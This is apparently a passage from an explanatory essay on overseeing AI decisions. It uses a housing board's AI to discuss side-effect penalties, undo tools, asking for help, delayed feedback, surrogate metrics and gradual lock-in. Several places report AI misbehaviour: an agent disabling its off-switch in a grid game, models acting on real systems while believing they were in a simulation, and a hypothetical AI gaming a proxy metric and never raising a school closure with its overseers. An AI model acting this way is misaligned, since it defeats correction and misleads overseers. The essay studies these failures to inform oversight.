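AI researchers have tried to build a similar caution into the AI itself, so that nobody has to list every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward when it closes off options. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible steps. An AI crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an AI making an omelette has to break eggs. Their penalty is

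Relative reachability penalty = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

*s* is the current state, *b* is a baseline, and *R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the AI can get from *s* to *x*. *R* is 1 if the AI is already at *x*, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. Suppose a toy city has ten possible states, and a demolition puts four of them out of reach without affecting the rest. If *R*(*b*, *x*) is 0.5 for each of those four, the penalty is 4 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.2. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the AI can return to the baseline, would reach its maximum after any irreversible act. Once an AI had broken one vase, that penalty would give it no reason to avoid breaking another 99.

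If the baseline is the state in which the AI started, the AI has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test game, it takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI may rescue a vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back where it will break. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and simulate what would follow in both cases so that delayed damage counts.

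Designers may also have given the AI the wrong goal and want to correct it later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalise changes in the AI's ability to pursue other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation:

Adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × (sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|) ÷ (sum over *i* of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing))

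*R* is now the ordinary reward, *Q*ᵢ is how well the AI could do at auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose the housing AI could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals: housing large families, filling a school and creating parks. A demolition would change the scores to 6, 9 and 15. The sizes of the changes add up to 10, and dividing by the original total of 30 gives 0.33. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the demolition lowers the AI's reward by 0.22.

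The penalty deliberately counts the gain in parks against the demolition too. Avoiding being switched off makes an AI better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

In simple grid games, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent damage that none of them described. But a version of the agent that compared outcomes only one step ahead still disabled its off-switch, because the shutdown came a step later. The games also had an agreed list of bad side effects, which a city does not. In a city, an average over all possible states gives a car park as much weight as a community that has lived together for thirty years, so someone still has to make the value judgment about which options deserve protection.

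Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the method to language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalised actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. They also let experience set λ:

New λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

ℓ is the harm observed after the last action, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one fully harmful step raises λ as much as 19 harmless steps lower it. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of harm was close to α.

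That guarantee covers the average rate of harm over a long run, so it suits mistakes that people can absorb. It doesn't suit a mistake like demolishing the wrong block, because the AI would become more careful only after the damage was done.

### What an undo button restores

Other researchers have developed ways to reverse an agent's actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the information it is working from) and its effects on the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse the effects.

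Tools for restoring an agent's context are fairly advanced. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of an agent's whole long-term memory after every change, so a user can ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier version. The system does not undo effects on outside services. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent abandon a failed approach and return to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. A housing board similarly needs to be able to repeal a rule and keep a record of why it did, because without the record it may pass the rule again.

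Rollback works very well when software controls the whole environment. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), an AI that could estimate which moves were reversible and take back bad ones had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two benchmark environments. Outside such environments, undo systems are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects such as payments. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the current state before every destructive action. It recommends human approval for sending emails and publishing messages, because a saved state may not help with those.

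In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools that agents can use into five classes. The housing examples here are only illustrations.

| Class | Housing example | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the waiting list | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft of the rules | 5.8% |
| Compensable at a known cost | Booking a builder who charges a fixed cancellation fee | 3.4% |
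| Hard to recover | Cancelling a tenant's entry pass | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | Publishing applicants' medical details | 21.5% |

An action can be fully undone only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last requirement is strict. The board can restore an old points table exactly, but an applicant may already have turned down a flat because of the new one.

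Undoing a change can also do new damage. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the later work, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the board reverses a bad change from March by restoring February's whole rulebook, it also removes the protection for disabled applicants that it added in April. To check an undo properly, the board has to look at what survived as well as whether the mistake is gone.

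### How often agents do something irreversible

The list of tools shows what agents could do, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best available figure for what they actually do. It examined 998,481 individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That estimate is reassuring, but Claude made it by judging each action in isolation, so it does not account for irreversibility that builds up over many steps. Claude also could not always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions.

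A small share per action can still add up over a task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%

In reality such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most tasks may have none and a few may have many.

In one test, focusing review on hard-to-undo actions would not have saved reviewers any work compared with a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Waghmare and Sufi's system considered how hard an action was to undo, and it also grew stricter about sending data out after an agent had read any. When they replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing was wrong, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Their system did cover more of the actions linked to attacks.

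### Asking before acting

An AI can't use a penalty or an undo button to predict whether an unfamiliar action will be disastrous. It can't safely find out by trying, but if it never tries anything new, it may miss something very good. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an AI that can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the same situation.

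The paper's first result is that, in general, an AI that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The exception is when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn from examples in ordinary settings, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. In that case, as the task gets longer, the share of decisions on which the AI asks for help and its added risk compared with the mentor can both approach zero.

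Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from avoiding disaster to doing useful work, in a world that nobody can reset. At each decision, their AI does the following:

1. It works out what it would do, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action.
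3. If that situation is close enough, it goes ahead, though it also asks at random now and then to keep learning.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.

The proof assumes a property called local generalisation. Copying the mentor's action from one situation to another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number. The added risk is therefore small if the situations are close enough.

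The number of questions grows roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an AI making a million decisions would ask a question on roughly 3% of them if *n* is 1, but on 53% if *n* is 10. A household on a waiting list takes far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

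The theorem assumes little about what the mentor knows. The mentor may be mistaken, but has to follow a fixed policy and reveal it whenever asked. The AI then does nearly as well as the mentor would have. If the housing board would have demolished the wrong block, the AI may demolish it too, and the theorem still holds. Any safety in the result comes from the mentor's ability to tell which actions lead to disaster without trying them, which requires long-run foresight when the disaster is decades away.

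A fixed policy also poorly describes a board that revises its values as it sees the effects of its rules. The AI has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to do. A block may resemble ten that the board was happy to clear, except that it contains the only clinic within walking distance. If the AI's descriptions of blocks leave out clinics, the AI will treat this one as familiar and won't ask the board about it.

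### Misjudging what can be undone

Calling an action reversible means predicting who will see it, what others will do next and whether the backup works. People who study the same tool often disagree. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and another 67 marked the tool as harder to undo. The tools' built-in descriptions implied a different class from the list in 118 of 481 cases. These disagreements show how much depends on judgement, but they are not error rates, since nobody knows the right answers.

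Errors in this direction are expensive because the label decides how closely anyone looks. In the demolition example, sealing the block with a reopening cost of £1 million was worth 5.5, and waiting was worth 5. Suppose there is a chance *e* that the block can't be reopened after all, perhaps because the empty building will rot. Sealing it is then worth

5.5 × (1 − *e*) + 1 × *e*

This beats waiting only if *e* is below one in nine, so a board that is 85% sure it can reverse the step should still wait.

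An AI, too, can misjudge whether an action can be undone. In incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models that had been told they were in a simulation acted on real outside systems. An AI that mistakes a real system for a simulated one will also be wrong about what a reset can undo.

Even a perfect backup restores only the data it contains. If the housing AI sends applicants' medical records to private landlords, the city can correct its database in a minute, but the landlords will still know who is ill. If the AI wrongly tells tenants that their building will be demolished, the city can withdraw the letter, but some tenants will have moved out and others will stop believing the city's letters. If the AI cancels a gas inspection, the city can book another for the next day, but a leak could kill someone overnight.

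The board can reduce these errors by treating an action as irreversible until someone has shown that it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats tools it doesn't recognise this way. The board could also rehearse a reversal, for instance by bringing back the old points in one district and recording what fails to return to normal.

It can't apply the same caution to everything, because the effects of waiting are sometimes irreversible too. The penalty methods compare each action with doing nothing or another cautious default, and in the demolition example, waiting loses only the £1 million. But a child who spends five years in a damp room doesn't get those years back when the board has the evidence to move the family up the list.

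## What happens when effects arrive late?

A housing board that relies on evidence has to wait years for some of what it most wants to know. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the point when someone can see its effects and trace them to that action. Long delays let damage continue unseen. They also make the cause harder to identify. If an effect takes eight years to appear, a board that changes one rule a month will have made 96 changes by then. Finally, long delays lead the board to overcorrect, because it keeps acting on a problem that its earlier corrections have already solved.

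Overshooting is the least obvious of these harms, because it can happen even when the board has found the right problem and the right remedy.

### Correcting with old figures

Suppose disabled applicants wait ten months longer than the board thinks fair. Each month the board adjusts the points to remove a fraction *k* of the excess, but its figures are *d* months old. If *x*(*t*) is the excess in month *t*, then

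*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *d*)

With current figures and *k* at 0.5, the excess halves every month. With figures five months old, the same policy makes the excess swing back and forth, further each time. The excess is gone after two months, but the reports still show ten months, so the board cuts disabled applicants' wait by another five months in each of the next four months. By month seven, they wait 22.5 months less than the board intended, and everyone else waits longer as a result. The board then reverses course, and by month 17 the excess is about 46 months.

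The excess settles at zero only if *k* is positive and below

2 × sin(π ÷ (2(2*d* + 1)))

with the angle in radians. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, derived this limit for a problem in computing, where processors train a neural network using slightly out-of-date values. In a small test on real data, training broke down where the formula predicted. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, give a stricter limit, below which the excess shrinks without swinging back and forth at all. It is *d*^*d* ÷ (*d* + 1)^(*d* + 1).

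| Age of the figures | Largest *k* that settles | Largest *k* without swings |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 1 |
| 1 month | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 months | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 12 months | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| 8 years | 0.016 | 0.004 |

So longer delays require gentler correction, which prolongs the original harm. With five-month-old figures and *k* at 0.06, the correction never overshoots, but the excess takes nine months to halve and two years to fall below one month. With eight-year-old figures, the fastest correction that avoids swings takes about 11 years to halve the excess.

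The board can do better by correcting half the excess once and then waiting until its figures reflect the change. With a five-month delay, the excess would halve immediately and fall below one month after 19 months. But the board has to make no further changes for months while its reports show a problem it has already partly solved.

It could also keep correcting every month if it subtracted the expected effects of earlier corrections that have not yet shown up in the figures. It would then know roughly how large the excess is now and could remove most of it at once. This requires forecasting what each pending change will do, but only a few months ahead.

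### The beer game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) tested whether people make this allowance for pending corrections. He used a board game that MIT had developed to teach management. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week, they fill orders from stock and order more from the next player up the chain, but the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

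Sterman collected records from 192 players and analysed the 44 whose games had few accounting errors, a selection that slightly favoured the better players. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Although customers never wanted more than eight cases a week, factory orders peaked at an average of 32. Players typically ran up a backlog of 35 unfilled orders, ordered heavily, and then had about 40 cases they didn't need.

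The players counted only about a third of the beer already on its way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. One factory player ordered two-thirds of the shortfall every week and ignored pending orders. The formula above gives a limit of less than half for a three-week delay, and this player's orders reached 50 cases a week. Sterman's rule worked best when it ordered the whole shortfall every week but counted every pending order.

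Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the true figures. If a housing board's own corrections make waiting times swing, the board might likewise blame migration, the economy or the AI, and try to forecast those better instead of changing how it responds.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persisted even when every player knew how likely each level of demand was. People also struggle with simpler problems of this kind. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, report that highly educated people often cannot work out how a stock, such as a national debt, changes as amounts flow in and out. In an earlier experiment, only 36% of MIT graduate students correctly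 sketched the water level in a bathtub from its inflow and outflow.

People can learn, however. Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that players of the beer game improved significantly with practice. But players get through dozens of simulated weeks in an hour and a half, while a board that waits six months for each result would need many years to get as much practice.

An AI could keep count of pending changes for the board. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles, and in the best set-up their costs were up to 80% lower than student teams' costs. But without further training or limits on their orders, the models sometimes placed extreme orders, and costs varied widely between runs of the same game.

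Early warnings don't always solve the problem of delay, and they can make overreaction worse. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) warned AI agents playing a version of the game that a storm might close the port supplying them. The agents ordered up to four times as much extra stock as a benchmark matched to the expected shortage. The warning raised average costs for all four models tested, significantly for two, while the best conventional ordering rule benefited slightly from it.

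### When people's behaviour changes slowly

Some effects arrive late because people take time to adapt. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether seeing ads on its search pages leads people to ignore them. Showing one random group more ads than another for several months is not enough, because seasonal changes and system updates can easily hide a slow change in attitude.

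They found two ways round this. One was to treat both groups identically once the trial ended. If one group still clicked less, its users must have learned to do so during the trial. The other was to show the new adverts to a fresh random sample of users each day and compare them with users who had been seeing those adverts for weeks. Both groups saw the same page on the same day, so the difference between them reflected what the long-exposed users had learned.

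Google studied ten changes to the number and ranking of its adverts, typically for about three months each. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen. Short tests can therefore make showing more adverts look more profitable. After these studies, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's adverts, say this was good for users and for the business.

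The housing board could use the first method. After using the new weighting in half the districts for a year, it could apply the same rules everywhere for a few months. If the trial districts still had fewer applicants than the others, the new weighting had probably discouraged people from applying.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from technology companies and universities. Most participants thought that short tests usually get the direction of a long-term effect right, at least online. At Netflix, for instance, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But two months is still a short time, and there are exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less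 active after two years. Participants agreed that systematic evidence is scarce, because companies run few long experiments and use them mostly to test important changes.

### Leaded petrol

Slow harms are much harder to detect when there is no unexposed group for comparison. American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died the following year, and its producers suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that longer and wider use might reveal harm, but scientists funded by the industry carried out most of the research over the next four decades.

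In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored several points lower on intelligence tests. By then the United States had begun to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust fumes. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021.

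The damage continued for decades, and its cause was hard to isolate. Children also took in lead from paint, pipes and food tins. Those with the most lead were often poor, and poverty affects test scores too. A loss of a few points on a test is impossible to notice in any one child.

Yet Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. He could predict this without forecasting American society in 1975, because he knew that lead is poisonous and builds up in the body, and could see that cars would spread it. An overseer who waits for measured harm makes no use of this kind of foresight. An overseer can't act on every warning, since some turn out to be false alarms. But lead was a known poison with a known route into the body, so it deserved much more monitoring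 than it got.

### Using early results as a stand-in

Instead of waiting for a late outcome, an overseer can measure something that appears sooner and predicts it. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens, with the statistician Hyunseung Kang, developed a way to combine several such proxies into one estimate, which they call a surrogate index. It works like this:

1. Take past records that contain both the early results *S* and the long-run outcome *Y*, along with background facts *X* about each person.
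2. Use these records to estimate the average *Y* for each combination of *S* and *X*. This is the index.
3. Run an experiment just long enough to measure *S* under the old and new policies.
4. Calculate the average index under each policy. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose the board wants to know whether a new rule will help tenants stay in their homes for ten years. In past records, 40% of households that asked for a transfer in their first year were still there after ten years, compared with 80% of the others. In a one-year trial, the new rule reduces transfer requests from 30% of households to 20%. The index therefore rises from 68% to 72%, and the board concludes that the rule will keep four more households in every hundred in their homes.

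*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind such an estimate. First, no hidden factor may affect both which policy people get and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the new policy must affect the long-run outcome only through the early results, so that if the board knows a household's early results and background, also knowing which policy applied to it would not improve the prediction. Third, the link between early and late results must be the same in the trial as in the old records.

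The method can work well when these assumptions roughly hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with the revenue a company earned over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two were statistically indistinguishable. Targeting customers based on their short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

But a policy can improve a proxy and worsen the outcome, even when the two normally rise together. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement with a service but drives users away in the long run. One explanation is a hidden cause that affects both the proxy and the outcome. In the housing example, tenants with relatives nearby may be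 less likely to request a transfer and more likely to stay for ten years. A rule that reduces transfer requests doesn't change how close tenants live to relatives, so fewer requests would not necessarily mean longer stays.

An AI makes this more likely if it is rewarded through the proxy. The housing AI could reduce transfer requests by proposing that anyone who makes one should lose points. The index would rise as before, while tenants became more unhappy and some eventually left. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call metric gaming. A company finds that people who are active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days, and activity on day seven stops predicting activity on day 60.

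Choosing a proxy therefore brings back some of the prediction that step-by-step oversight was meant to avoid, as simulated hindsight does. Someone has to judge that transfer requests will still indicate in ten years what they indicated in the past, and that the new rule won't affect the outcome in some other way. This is easier than forecasting the whole city, because the board has only one link to examine and some records to check it against. But a ten-year index has to come from people housed at least ten years ago, under different rules, and a truly new policy has no such history.

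Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for checking a proxy, and that even a few are valuable. The board could keep a few districts on an old set of rules for ten years. The results would show a later board which proxies to trust, though they would come too late to help with this year's proposals. In the meantime, a bad early figure is a good reason to pause a rule, but a good early figure is much weaker evidence that the rule is safe to extend.

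### Effects nobody will ever trace

Some effects are too remote to estimate with any proxy or experiment. If the board gives a flat to one family instead of another, the children will grow up with different neighbours, and some will have children with people they would otherwise never have met. Those children will have descendants of their own. In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, the philosopher James Lenman (2000) used this kind of case to attack consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He argued that the effects people can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so consequences give them very little reason to prefer one action to another.

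The argument threatens any overseer who judges actions by their results. The usual reply separates the part of the comparison that the board can see from the part that it can't:

Expected difference = foreseeable difference + (expected remote effects of *a* − expected remote effects of *s*)

Here *a* is the proposal and *s* the present rules, as before. If the board has no reason to think that either option is more likely to produce a future tyrant or a great doctor, the two terms in brackets are equal and cancel, however large the remote effects might turn out to be. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends this reasoning for what she calls simple cases.

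Her complex cases are harder because people have reasons to expect remote effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Placing families with young children on one estate might build a community that supports its members for generations, or it might start a concentration of poverty that lasts as long. The board can't assume that these possibilities cancel out, since each has a plausible mechanism.

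Philosophers disagree about how much this reply achieves. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than Greaves believes. *Clues for Consequentialists*, by contrast, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a particular act. On that view, the board has good reason to move children out of damp rooms without knowing what any of them will go on to do.

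An overseer can reasonably disregard remote effects when nothing suggests that they favour one option, as with most monthly changes to a points table. But the fact that the overseer will never see an effect is not enough reason to disregard it. Henderson had a specific reason to expect harm from lead, and that reason would have been just as good if the harm had taken two centuries to appear.

Better monitoring won't settle the decision when the reasons conflict. Keeping options open is valuable when the board expects to learn more, but it helps less here because the evidence may never arrive. The board has to decide based on the effects it can foresee and its view of what is fair, knowing that it may have left out something more important than either.

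## Can small, acceptable steps lead to a state that cannot be left?

An overseer who keeps every step reversible can still end up in lock-in, a state that is impossible or very hard to leave. An action is usually easiest to undo right away, before later steps depend on it. After that, going back means undoing those steps too.

Suppose the housing board hands lettings to its AI in ten steps. The AI first drafts the offer letters, then ranks the applicants, then keeps the only up-to-date files, and so on. Reversing a step costs £10,000 if the board does it immediately, plus £10,000 for every later step that relies on it. If each step relies on all the earlier ones, returning to the start after ten steps costs £550,000, even though each step could have been reversed for £10,000 when it was taken.

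### Choices that remove other choices

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells Kahn's example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train ran in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, which dismayed commuters.

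Someone who drove on a fine day was deciding how to make one trip, not whether Ithaca should have a train. Suppose the line lost $20,000 a year, and 1,000 residents would each have paid $30 a year to have a train available in bad weather. Keeping it would have been worth $10,000 a year more than it cost, but residents could pay only for trips they took, not for having the train available.

The board could lose a school in the same way. Each month the AI proposes letting a few more large flats to childless couples who have waited longer than the families on the list. Each letting is fair under the rules, and the board could change course the following month. After four years the school has too few pupils and closes, which makes the estate less attractive to families. The board never voted on whether to keep the school, because the AI never raised the question in its monthly proposals.

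### When each choice makes the next one easier

W. Brian Arthur, an economist, modelled a different route to lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A buyer compares

Payoff of A = *a* + *s* × *n*(A)

Payoff of B = *b* + *s* × *n*(B)

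and takes the higher. Here *a* and *b* are how much this buyer likes each technology for its own sake, *n* is the number of earlier buyers, and *s* is how much each of them adds. A buyer who naturally prefers B will therefore choose A once

*n*(A) − *n*(B) > (*b* − *a*) ÷ *s*

Suppose two companies sell AI systems for allotting homes. Half of all cities prefer A and half prefer B, and they buy in random order. A city values its favourite at 10 and the other system at 5.5. Each city already using a system adds 1 to its value, because staff can move between cities that use the same one. At first every city buys its favourite, so each sale is equally likely to go to A or B. Once either system is five cities ahead, every later city buys it. Reaching that lead takes 25 purchases on average. If A gets three ahead by luck, it has an 80% chance of being the first to lead by five.

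The winner need not be the better system, and it becomes harder to dislodge as its lead grows. When A leads by five, a subsidy worth just over 0.5 would persuade the next city that prefers B to buy B, but when A leads by 55, the subsidy would have to be worth more than 50. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur warned that small subsidies would fail after lock-in, while large ones would drive out the dominant technology instead.

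Arthur's best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose inventor arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that a rival layout was much faster, so the keyboard is weak evidence that people get stuck with inferior technology. Lock-in also does not always occur. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the best dam sites fill up, which leaves room for other kinds of power station, and rivals can coexist if the benefits of extra users level off. An overseer can check for this kind of lock-in by asking whether each use of the AI makes the next use more attractive.

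### Losing the means to go back

People may also lose the skills or institutions they would need to return. Suppose the city has 40 officers who can allot flats without the AI. Each year 10% of them leave, and the city hires no replacements because the AI handles most allotments. The city could start hiring again in any month, but after ten years only about 14 of the officers remain, and after twenty about five, so hardly anyone is left to train newcomers.

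This can begin before the AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A young person who expects the AI to allot flats in five years has little reason to train as a housing officer now. The shortage of officers then becomes a reason to use the AI.

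### The self-torturer

In each of these cases, people find every step acceptable but dislike where the steps lead. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, reduced this to a thought experiment. A person wears a device that passes electric current through the body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week the wearer can try out all the settings, but must then return to the current one and either stay there or move up by one and receive $10,000. The wearer can never go back down.

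Neighbouring settings feel the same, so taking the money seems sensible every week. By setting 1,000 the wearer has $10 million and would give it all back to switch the device off. The wearer's preferences form a loop: they prefer setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but they prefer 0 to 1,000.

One reply, set out in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024), is that the wearer is wrong to prefer every next step. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to someone who is already rich, while the pain keeps rising, so at some setting the next payment stops being worth the added pain. Suppose payment number *n* adds 1,000 ÷ *n* units of wellbeing, and the pain from each setting reduces wellbeing by 10 units. The wearer should stop at about setting 100. Moving to 101 loses only a tenth of a unit, which nobody would notice, but at setting 1,000 the wearer is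 about 2,500 units worse off than with the device off.

A difference between two settings that is too small to feel may still be measurable. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed having the wearer try the settings repeatedly and describe the pain each time. If the wearer calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, the second probably hurts slightly more.

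In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this doesn't cover repeated risk. Suppose each cigarette has the same small chance of causing cancer. Every choice to smoke another is then identical, so there is no cigarette at which smoking stops being worth it. The same would be true if each new delegation from a board to the AI carried a 0.1% chance of irreparable harm. No single delegation would look reckless, but after 1,000 the chance of such harm would be 63%.

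Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a whole pattern of steps can be a mistake even if no single step is, and that a person with a long-term aim may refuse a step that looks worthwhile on its own. On this view, the board may refuse a good proposal, but the view doesn't specify which one.

Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains only why it is wrong to break a plan, when someone who never made one and went all the way to 1,000 has also acted irrationally. White concludes that people should judge their choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not they made them. By that standard, a housing board can't excuse a bad outcome by saying it never set a limit.

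Budolfson doubts that anyone could choose a good stopping point in advance, because a person can't know what it is like to live with both the pain and the wealth until it happens. He advises continuing until the best point has clearly passed, then stopping. This works if going slightly too far does little damage, but it is bad advice if the next step closes a school or removes the last person who knows how to do a job.

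### Setting limits before they are needed

These solutions suggest two precautions for an overseer. The first is to compare each proposal with the starting point as well as with last month. This can reveal a large change made in small steps, but perhaps only late. In the example above, the wearer is better off than at the start until about setting 715, long after the best place to stop. The second precaution is therefore to compare the present with the best state so far, and to check whether recent steps are still helping.

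The other precaution is to set stopping rules in advance. The board could decide in the first year that it will give the AI no further tasks if fewer than 25 officers can allot flats unaided. When the board reaches that limit, it will be tempted to make an exception, for the same reasons it approved the previous step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes precommitment, or restricting one's own later choices, as a remedy for this kind of temptation. The board could precommit by letting only the city council change the limit, after a public hearing.

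Budolfson's objection still matters, because the first-year board may have chosen badly. Fifteen officers might be enough, or 25 might already be too few. The council should be able to revise the number if it learns something new, but the argument that one fewer officer won't matter is not new information.

The wearer of Quinn's device can also try setting 1,000 in the first week and find out how bad it is. The board can't visit a city where an AI has made all the housing decisions for twenty years, so it has to imagine which losses would be hard to repair. That takes some foresight, but not a forecast of when the losses would happen.

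### When the standard moves

Suppose disabled applicants wait 12 months on average, and the board accepts any change that lengthens the wait by less than 3%. If the AI's proposals lengthen it by 2% a month, the board will approve all of them, and after five years the average wait will be just over 39 months. The board would have refused a wait that long in the first year, but it sees nothing unusual because it compares each proposal only with the previous month.

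The board's members may change along with the figures. Those who joined in year four never saw a 12-month wait, and longer-serving members have got used to explaining why the wait is long. Showing everyone the original figure helps, but it doesn't settle what to do, because the board's values may also have changed for good reasons. Lindblom expected officials to learn what they care about, and holding a board to its original standards would prevent that learning.

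It is hard to tell learning from drift, but a useful sign is whether the board can say what it learned. Someone else can check a reason such as "We found that a long wait does less harm than we thought, because most applicants already have adapted homes." "People have stopped complaining" may only mean that applicants have given up. The board could also show the original and present rules, without dates, to residents who had no part in the changes. If most preferred the original rules, the board should reopen the question, though it would not have to restore them. A large departure from the original rules is a better reason to hold this kind of review than to veto a change.

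### When the AI helps to form the standard

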